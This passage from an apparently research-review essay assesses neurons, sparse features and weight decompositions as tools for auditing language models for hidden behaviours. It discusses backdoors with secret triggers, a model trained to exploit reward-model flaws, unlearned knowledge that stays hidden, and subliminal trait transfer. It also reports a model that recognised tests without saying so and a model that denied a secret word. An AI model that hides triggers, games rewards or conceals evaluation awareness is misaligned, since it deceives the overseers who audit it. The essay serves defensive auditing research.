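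The answer works for single neurons on typical text, but weak contributions from many neurons can add up. If 1,000 neurons each push a logit up by 0.01, their total of 10 outweighs a single neuron that pushes it down by 5. The ablation experiment shows that such sums rarely have much effect on the average prediction in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They could still matter in a rare behaviour, and the possible damage to reasoning suggests that they matter more in some kinds of text than in others. An auditor who has found a circuit of strongly active neurons can test whether weaker contributions matter by ablating everything weaker and checking whether the behaviour persists.

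Unusual text is a more serious problem. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want to understand models partly to anticipate what they will do in new situations, so the text that researchers use to study neurons matters a great deal. The post lists kinds of text on which the descriptions might fail:

- patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
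- random words strung together
- glitch tokens such as "solidgoldmagikarp", which are known to make some models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise during training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation of the model's behaviour should tell us more than we would learn from reading the prompt. A description such as "fires on questions about Colorado" could fail that test even if it is perfectly accurate.

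The synthesised inputs partly answer this objection, since they show that descriptions can hold beyond the text the agents derived them from. But the agents chose those inputs based on the descriptions, so they would miss a secret trigger that the descriptions don't cover. If a phrase occurs once in 100 billion tokens, a corpus of 10 billion has only about a 10% chance of containing it, and a phrase that somebody planted during fine-tuning may not occur in ordinary text at all. If the phrase isn't in the corpus, describing the corpus more carefully won't reveal it.

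### What counts as one job

In 2023, an early automated project rated 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata now finds one main job in about 90% of poles. Models and tools have improved since then, but the definition of a job has also changed. The early ratings measured whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common. The newer studies also examine what the neuron writes or which circuits it belongs to, and these tests can give different results for the same neuron.

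| What the researcher groups | The "John" neuron |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | Two jobs, password cracking and the Gospels |
| Words that it promotes | One job, "John" |
| Circuits that it belongs to | One or two modes, depending on how similar the circuits must be |

A critic could say that the field has made neurons interpretable by redefining "interpretable". Tigges and colleagues argue, fairly, that people's sense of what belongs together is a poor guide to how a network computes. Later layers receive only the neuron's output. If that output means "John" in both cases, there is no ambiguity to resolve, and the first row of the table reflects the reader's categories more than the neuron. But to find out how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% is real, someone would have to apply the same definition to the old and new models.

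The newer definitions also have a drawback for auditors. Suppose a neuron helps a model write insecure code, and fine-tuning has connected it to a secret phrase. Its output has one clear meaning, so by that measure it has one job, and its label would give an auditor no reason to suspect one of its triggers. A list of the words it promotes could lead the auditor to the neuron but not to the phrase. The passages that activate it would reveal the phrase only if the auditor's text contained it. Using both kinds of evidence is safer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) do this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they choose neurons by their most activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. This method helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

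## Neurons and learned features in audits of hidden behaviour

Auditors can use neurons or learned features to find leads on a hidden behaviour, to confirm a suspicion, or to argue that a model has no hidden behaviour. Leads can be useful even if most are wrong, provided they are easy to check. Confirming a suspicion requires an experiment that shows the unit causes the behaviour, and arguing that a model has no hidden behaviour requires a search thorough enough that finding nothing counts as evidence.

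### Detecting harmful text

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could detect harmful text without labelled examples. They picked neurons whose descriptions and effects matched the harm they were looking for, and used the neurons' activations as the detector. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

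Learned features have also done worse than simpler methods. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary probes in conditions that should have favoured the features, such as very few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage. On AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts or steering models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a plain probe detected harmful requests better than SAE features did, and cut back its research on SAEs.

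In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how features represent known properties. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they could control how often any two properties occurred together. Probes again did much better than SAEs. Most SAE features responded to only one property, but each property was spread across many features, and adding features to a classifier kept helping substantially until it had at least ten. The study also tested "neurons", but these were coordinates of the residual stream, so it provides no evidence about MLP neurons.

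Most methods, including probes, performed worse when two properties had a correlation above 0.5 in the training sentences. Auditors who collect their own examples could easily run into this problem. If all their examples of insecure code are in Python, their detector may track Python rather than insecure code.

Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods whenever researchers know which concept they are looking for. This leaves open whether neurons or learned features can help auditors find a trait they don't already know about.

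### Steering and its side effects

Shone and Dunlap steer a model with a neuron by adding the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, in effect switching the neuron on regardless of the text. They found that this worked about as well as trained methods. That may not be a high standard, since on AxBench a plain prompt worked better than every method that changed the model's internals. But an auditor steers a model to find out whether a particular unit causes a behaviour, and a prompt can't test that.

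A steering experiment is convincing only if it changes the suspected behaviour and little else. Mueller and colleagues found that steering one SAE feature generally changed several properties of the text, even though most features had responded to only one property. The encoder determines when a feature is active, but the effect of steering it depends on how later layers use its direction. An auditor who suppresses a "deception" feature and sees fewer false statements should therefore check whether the model has simply become vaguer or stopped answering.

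Steering experiments also need a control, such as steering in random directions. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They were worried about modified open models that individuals share online. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

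### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can directly measure how well an auditing method works by planting a trait in a model and asking auditors to find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

In the best-known audit of this kind, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores their answers but has flaws. Marks and colleagues taught their model about such flaws and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

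Four teams investigated the model, and three worked out its objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were one of several techniques in the audit, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. This is good evidence that learned features can supply a lead, but weaker evidence that they were necessary, because the successful teams could also search the model's training data. The fourth team had neither the data nor the model's weights, so its failure doesn't show whether the data or the weights mattered more. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has since announced an open-source replication of the model, so other groups could test the tools separately.

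### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers make many models by finetuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. An auditor who has access to the original model can look for what changed, which researchers call model diffing. Anthropic compares it to the tools that show programmers the 50 lines an update changed, so they don't have to audit a million.

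Neurons suit this comparison because finetuning starts from the base model's weights. Neuron 500 in a given layer is the same unit in both models, so an auditor can run the same text through each model and subtract one activation from the other. Suppose that neuron's average activation on requests for code rises from 0.2 to 1.7 after finetuning, and the passages that activate it most strongly are about software vulnerabilities. That would be a good lead, but not proof that the neuron makes the model write insecure code.

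Comparing learned features between two models takes an extra step, because separately trained dictionaries would differ even if the models were identical. Researchers can instead train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of both models and gives each feature one direction in each. If a feature's direction is long in the finetuned model and close to zero in the base model, finetuning probably added it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) notes that researchers have applied crosscoders to backdoors and to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly much more widely. The paper adds that a crosscoder can compare a base model with only one finetuned model and requires additional training.

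Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after finetuning in models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had acquired a trait through subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a student model trains on a teacher's output and picks up one of the teacher's traits, although the output is unrelated to that trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that even a backdoor can partly pass to a student this way. Their student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none with a male name. Reading the training data would do little to reveal this kind of transfer, so an auditor has to examine the student itself.

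In these cases, finetuning seems to reuse neurons for functions they had already acquired in pretraining. If that holds generally, descriptions of the base model's neurons should still apply after finetuning, and the auditor only has to work out which neurons the model now uses differently. Those descriptions would be less useful for auditing a model retrained from scratch, because most of its neurons may have no counterpart in the base model.

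### A blind audit of 68 models

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons help an auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, the test used 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. The researchers took 63 from public sources and trained the other five. Ten of the 68 were clean controls, and the other 58 contained hidden behaviours, such as false beliefs, exploiting flaws in a reward, or assuming the user's gender. Some made the model play a game in which it gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and denied it when the user guessed correctly.

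The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received a folder for each model but no information about how that model was trained. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| What the auditor could do | Behaviours correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Read the model's outputs | 40% |
| Also steer the model along the largest changes from finetuning | 61% |
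| Also read neurons | 75% |

Neuron readings account for 14 of the 35 percentage points between the worst and best results. The other 21 came from steering along directions that the auditor could find without interpreting any neurons. The gain from neurons is still substantial, since the auditor with neuron readings did better on 31 of the 68 models and worse on one, apparently compared with the auditor that saw only outputs. But none of the three sets used learned features in place of neurons, so the audit doesn't show which unit would have helped more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the auditor and also judged the answers against descriptions of the training, so the judge might share some of the auditor's mistakes.

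One model in the test had learned to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. This was possible because finetuning had to change some weights to connect the year to the food, and those changes exist whatever the prompt contains. Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods for finding such changes directly in the weights.

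This matters because ordinary prompts rarely contain an attacker's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method that allows for this. It trains on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and does not assume that any of them contains the trigger or anything close to it.

### What unlearning leaves in place

Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, from a model. They usually check the result with an exam. If the model scores no better than chance, the knowledge seems to be gone.

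Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The usual exam asks for the letter of the right answer. They also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer, without any letters. An invented example shows how the two tests can disagree when the right answer is C:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
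| Probability of the letter | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Relative probability of the answer's text | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

This model would be marked wrong on the usual exam, although it clearly favours the right answer. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the 23 scored close to 25% on the usual exam, which is what guessing would give.

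A model could rank some right answers first without knowing any cybersecurity, for example because they are better written than the wrong ones. The ideal comparison would therefore be a model that had never read the material. But other experiments suggest that much of the knowledge is still there. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger finetuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on other deleted facts that the models could not have worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

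Neither the answer probabilities nor Deeb and Roger's experiment involves looking at neurons. Neurons are more useful for showing how knowledge is hidden in the models, and Shone and Dunlap found two main ways this happens. One is that some unlearning methods create something like a backdoor, where text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that look most successful on the usual exam seem to work this way.

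Other methods, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, suppress the answer near the end of the computation. The model seems to compute the right answer in its middle layers before later layers suppress it. In these models, some neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with one method. Auditors might ignore such neurons. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama finds a state capital, for instance, they left out 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the same filter could hide this kind of suppression from an auditor.

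In several of the unlearned models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some right answers back in first place. This shows that those neurons matter, but restoring them may also bring back part of the missing knowledge. A second experiment avoids this problem. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap found that cybersecurity questions shifted the model's activations in one overall direction. Removing the shift raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. Deleting a direction cannot add knowledge about hundreds of different questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the model.

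For an auditor, this is a strong example of confirming a suspicion. The researchers suspected a particular kind of hidden knowledge, changed a small part of the model and saw the knowledge return. But the cleanest of these experiments used a direction for the whole shift rather than a neuron or a feature from a dictionary.

### Planted traits and unplanned ones

Methods that find planted traits may not find traits that nobody planted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after finetuning on a narrow subject. The difference in activations reflected that subject even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it produce text similar to its finetuning data. An unwanted trait acquired gradually, among millions of unrelated examples, might leave no such obvious trace.

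Szablewski and colleagues tested this concern by giving small models the same traits by different methods. The three traits were a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each family of models, the researchers adjusted the training so that every version showed the trait about equally often. Otherwise, one method's traits might have been easier to find only because they were stronger.

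They then used several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often the oracles led an investigator to the right trait. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. In the copied versions, a student model of a different type learned the trait from a teacher's answers.

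| How the model got the trait | Trait identified |
|---|---|
| Average of all seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Changes to the data in the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Copied from teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Copied from teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from teachers trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Changing the original training data is probably closest to how an unplanned trait arises, and it made the traits much harder to find than the average method did. Mixing unrelated examples into the finetuning data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it made the trait harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four. The order of the training data mattered little, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the results.

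Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main comparison because they got so little reliable signal from them. They did not test single neurons, but they applied the J-lens to differences in activations, and its success also varied widely with the training method. Their models had only about a billion parameters and harmless traits, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. Still, the results are a reason to treat the 75% in Shone and Dunlap's audit cautiously. That audit used LoRA adapters, which confine each change to a limited number of directions and may therefore make finetuning unusually easy to trace.

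The unlearned models are more like an unplanned problem, because their developers wanted to delete the knowledge and had not meant to teach the models to hide it. But Shone and Dunlap knew which knowledge to look for and could compare each model with its original. An auditor of a new frontier model may have neither advantage. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked best with a reference model, and note that many frontier models have no natural one. Comparing models neuron by neuron also requires both to descend from the same trained weights. Developers can use their own earlier versions, but outside auditors may not have access to them.

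Audits of production models also use tools based on neither neurons nor sparse features. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One language model turns a vector from the residual stream into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

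In that audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. This behaviour was unplanned and occurred in a model that people went on to use, so it is more relevant to practice than another planted trait. However, training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, so a fluent one can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents using these descriptions also outperformed the baselines, and could succeed without the model's training data.

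Lindsey reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose models completely to working on problems that affect safety work now. One of these is investigating past incidents, including cyber exploits that Claude and other AI systems directed at real people and systems. Investigators start with a known behaviour and look for its cause, so a unit that helps explain one incident can be valuable even if it would be a poor tool for searching the whole model.

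### When an audit finds nothing

Neither unit has comparable evidence behind it when an auditor wants to argue that a model is clean. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds it 75% of the time without ever accusing a clean model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to:

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) = 2.7%

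If the detection rate were 40%, as in the audits that used only outputs, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 6%. If it were 10.8%, the rate at which activation oracles revealed traits from the original preference training, the chance would still be about 9%, so the auditor would learn very little from finding nothing. The auditor of a new model does not know which of these detection rates applies.

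False alarms are also hard to measure. Shone and Dunlap's test had ten clean controls, and an auditor that wrongly accused a quarter of clean models would still have about a 6% chance of clearing all ten. Repeating an audit with the same tools helps less than independent attempts would, because each attempt has the same gaps. Finetuning can change attention weights, for example, which contain no neurons, and a dictionary may have no feature for a rare trigger. If three attempts were independent, an auditor with a 75% detection rate would miss a behaviour in all three less than 2% of the time, but shared gaps make the actual rate higher.

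Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Developers could get a more relevant detection rate by planting many kinds of traits, at different stages of training, in copies of the model they want to audit, and counting how many a blind auditor finds. The rate would still apply only to traits similar to the planted ones.

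## Structure spread across many neurons

An audit that lists neurons or features can miss a behaviour that no single one of them produces. For example, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many related neurons to make a model get one fact wrong.

Suppose a model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel, and the logit for "John" is 5 higher than the logit for "Luke". Five neurons each add 1.5 to the "John" logit. Ablating any one of them leaves a lead of 3.5, and the answer changes only after four are ablated. An auditor who ablated neurons one at a time and kept only those that changed the answer would therefore miss all five. Scoring each neuron by how far it moves the logit avoids this mistake.

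The result shows that a distributed fact can be readable, but it doesn't give the auditor a single unit for the fact. The model also uses the neurons for "Gospel" and "author" for many other facts. A planted false belief could use the same kind of neurons, each with an accurate and innocuous description, because the falsehood would lie in how the model combines them.

"Related" is also an easy standard to meet. Almost any neuron active on a question about the Gospels will have something to do with religion or books. The finding is informative only if the neurons that matter are more closely related to the fact than other active neurons are.

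### The same meaning at different layers

The five "John" neurons could be in five different layers. An auditor could still group them by what they write if an output vector means much the same thing in whichever layer it is added. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, although other researchers had reported that representations change from layer to layer. If a neuron in layer 10 promotes "John", adding its vector at layer 20 should usually promote "John" as well.

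This concerns only what neurons output. Two neurons with the same output vector can have completely different gate and up weights, so one might respond to the Gospels and the other to a secret phrase. It also holds in most layers but not all, and the early layers are the hardest to check because the Jacobian lens works so poorly there.

### Rings and curves

A list of separate directions can't fully describe some quantities. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points on a ring, as Hewitt notes, citing earlier work. A dictionary could have one feature for each day, which would let an auditor identify the day the model represents. But the list would omit the order of the days and any computation that uses the ring, such as moving forward three days by rotating three sevenths of a turn, which takes Saturday to Tuesday.

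*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will break. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. It represents the running count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions of the activation space.

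Storing the count along a suitable curve lets a later unit detect "about 40 characters". If the unit's weights match the direction of the curve's point for 40, its input peaks there and falls on both sides. If the count were stored along one direction, a single weighted sum could detect "more than 40" but not "about 40", because the sum would keep rising with the count.

Gurnee and colleagues found families of sparse features that divide the curve into stretches. They compare these features to place cells, nerve cells that each respond when an animal is in a particular location. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in SAE features from open models, and found that automatic descriptions often missed the features' role in counting. An auditor's list could therefore include many features for a single count, with labels that never mention counting.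 The list would also leave out how the model uses the count, with attention heads that "twist" the curve to help the model estimate how much room is left on the line.

Auditors can handle this by treating the whole curve as one unit with several coordinates. In an earlier note, Anthropic argued that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. It was much more worried about representations that break the rules of linear addition and scaling, which would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

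### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt's steering vectors break both rules. One vector made the model do four different tasks at four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment, although under the scaling rule a longer vector should only mean more of the same concept. Two of the vectors added up to a vector for an unrelated task, when by the addition rule their sum should mean both concepts together.

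Ordinary neurons can easily produce this kind of effect. Let z be the distance that an activation extends along some direction, and combine three ReLU neurons:

response = ReLU(z − 1) − 2 × ReLU(z − 2) + ReLU(z − 3)

The response is 1 when z is 2, and 0 when z is below 1 or above 3. Three more neurons with thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 would respond only when z is near 5. The same direction could then trigger one behaviour at a strength of 2 and another at 5. This shows that nothing in the architecture enforces the scaling rule, though Hewitt's vector may work differently.

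Learned features depend on both rules, because a dictionary describes each activation vector as a sum of fixed directions, each with a strength and a label. If a direction's meaning changes with its strength, its label is sometimes wrong. Neurons have the same problem. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", and a description of that vector's effect could be right at an activation of 2 and wrong at 8.

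An auditor would have a harder time finding units whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If 1,000 units are active on a token, they form almost 500,000 pairs, and someone who has described every unit correctly could still miss what some pairs do together.

Hewitt argues that vectors from SAEs or from averages of activations are no more natural than vectors found by an optimiser, and points out that vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better. Anyone who objects that Hewitt's vectors are artificial because an optimiser searched for them should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

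Part of a definition is available for neurons. The model itself produces each neuron's output vector, so an auditor can record the vector's strengths on real text and test the neuron's description over that range. This wouldn't cover unusual inputs or all combinations of neurons, but it would show whether Hewitt's problem affects the units the auditor reads. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and objects mainly to relying on this without checking.

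### Attention heads need their own units

A list of MLP neurons omits attention, which is made up of heads rather than neurons. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. How well the query matches a key determines how strongly the head attends to that token, and a separate pair of matrices determines what it copies from that token.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write in *HeadVis* that heads are harder to display than neurons because a head combines these two circuits, works in many dimensions at once and acts across the whole context. They also warn that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. In earlier work that they cite, a head that seemed to predict the next item in a sequence also copied text, made comparisons and produced acronyms. Using whole heads as units would therefore bring back the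 problem of mixed responses. In a toy model with fewer heads than attention patterns to learn, Anthropic had also found an arrangement much like the one in the toy model of superposition.

Leaving attention out of an audit could matter. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention, where keys carrying a "harm detection" feature interacted with queries carrying a "refusal" feature and reduced attention to the correct answer.

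Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. That experiment alone does not show that the mechanism is in attention, because MLP layers may also read the feature, so tracing the queries and keys also matters. An auditor who read only neurons might find some that help write "harm" or "refusal" into the residual stream, but would not see how the two combine to hide the answer.

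### Connections that mean nothing

Turner and colleagues explain that even a perfect set of features would leave misleading connections, because all the features communicate through a stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart. The direct connection between two units, called a virtual weight, is roughly the dot product of the vector that the first unit writes and the vector that the second one reads. Misleading connections make it harder to read the model's program from these weights alone, without running the model on any particular text.

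Two neighbouring blocks in Llama-3.1-8B have 14,336 neurons each, which makes about 206 million pairs between them. If the neurons' vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions, about 140,000 of these pairs would have a dot product above 0.05. A real connection of that size would therefore be very hard to pick out.

Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer and split it into virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. They scored each weight on effectiveness, the size of its effect on the model's outputs, and on helpfulness, whether ablating it worsens or improves the model's predictions. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so an auditor can't remove the interference by deleting the small ones. Larger models seem to have the same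 problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

Deleting every weight that ordinary text never uses could remove a backdoor from the auditor's map while leaving it in the model, because a connection between a secret phrase and insecure code would also look useless on ordinary text. Genuine interference can matter too. Anthropic mentions a hypothesis that it is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

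### Splitting the weights

Another approach divides up the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a method called VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition, which they developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each read one direction and write one direction. A small example, with semicolons between the rows, is:

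(3, 1; 1, 3) = 2 × (1, 1; 1, 1) + (1, −1; −1, 1)

The input (1, 1) gives the output (4, 4), which comes entirely from the first part of the matrix. The input (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which comes entirely from the second. If the two output numbers are the inputs to two neurons, each example involves both neurons but only one part of the matrix. Splitting the weights can therefore isolate a mechanism that uses several neurons. It also doesn't require every concept to be a single direction. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes VPD's predecessor, presents this kind of method as a possible way to handle multidimensional features.

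VPD trains the parts so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed on each token. The model's output should also stay close to the original when the unneeded parts are switched off in any combination, fully or partly. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the combination that changes the output most.

An example from Braun and colleagues shows why the search matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They tried to identify the subcomponents responsible, both with and without the search.

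| Subcomponents in the circuit | Probability of "her" with the others off | With the others in the most damaging combination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Six parts are enough to produce the word, and they suggest a simple explanation in which one path carries femaleness from "princess" and another predicts a pronoun after "lost". But the model also contains parts that push towards other words, and the six-part circuit includes nothing to suppress them. Small circuits of neurons or features could mislead in the same way if researchers test them only by switching everything else off.

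The method also works on attention. In one layer, a single query part and a single key part together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing their interaction eliminated that attention in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate. A list of heads or neurons would not have shown this as one mechanism.

### What the number of live parts suggests

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were "alive", meaning they were necessary at least occasionally. The model used an average of 205 per token. The live subcomponents cover attention as well as the MLPs, which have 12,288 neurons in total. In the second layer, 386 of the 848 live subcomponents are in attention and 462 are in the MLP, which has 3,072 neurons.

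They then varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number. The number alive stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders used more features. This is encouraging for auditors because it suggests that the number of parts in the model doesn't depend on how many someone asks for. It also fits Linsefors's expectation that MLP layers don't compute more separate things than they have neurons.

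However, the count's accuracy depends on the decomposition's. When Braun and colleagues kept only the parts that VPD marked as needed, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8 to 12% of its training. The missing computation could include many rare mechanisms, which a network would pack together according to the theory of superposition. The strength of the training penalties could also affect the count, even if the available space doesn't.

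VPD was not very robust to its own test either. A longer search for damaging combinations still found some that completely changed the model's predictions. VPD also has difficulty with mechanisms that are always in use, because it tells parts apart by when the model depends on them. This difficulty is acknowledged in a comment on the forum post announcing the work. One of the six parts in the "princess" circuit responded to scientific text as well as to women's names, so even these parts can have mixed responses.

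### Choosing the unit to fit the question

With so many kinds of structure, an auditor might choose a different unit for each question. For example, they can use a curve to explain where a line breaks, and a query and a key to explain why the model withheld an answer. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team is now studying models at several levels of abstraction. Cammarata argues for neurons but would also treat each neuron and circuit according to its role rather than apply one standard to all.

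This works best when the auditor already has a behaviour to explain, because experiments can show whether the chosen unit explains it. It helps less when the auditor wants to show that a model contains nothing harmful, since there is no particular behaviour to guide the choice. It may also hide a gap in the theory. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as a circuit is the hard part and that researchers have treated it as a detail.

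Audits are also harder to compare when each can choose its own unit. If one audit finds 200 neurons behind a behaviour and another finds 150 subcomponents behind it, the second mechanism isn't necessarily simpler. Even with neurons as the agreed unit, inneratom-ai's counting method gave a share more than twice as large as the one Tigges and colleagues had reported keeping.

The choice of unit can also bias a single audit. Suppose an auditor tries four kinds of unit, and each has a 5% chance of suggesting a harmful mechanism that isn't there. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. An auditor who hopes to clear the model could instead report only a unit that showed nothing. Naming the unit before the audit would limit both problems, though the auditor might miss structure that another unit would have shown. Auditors who use different units can still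 compare how much of a behaviour their interventions remove and what else those interventions change.
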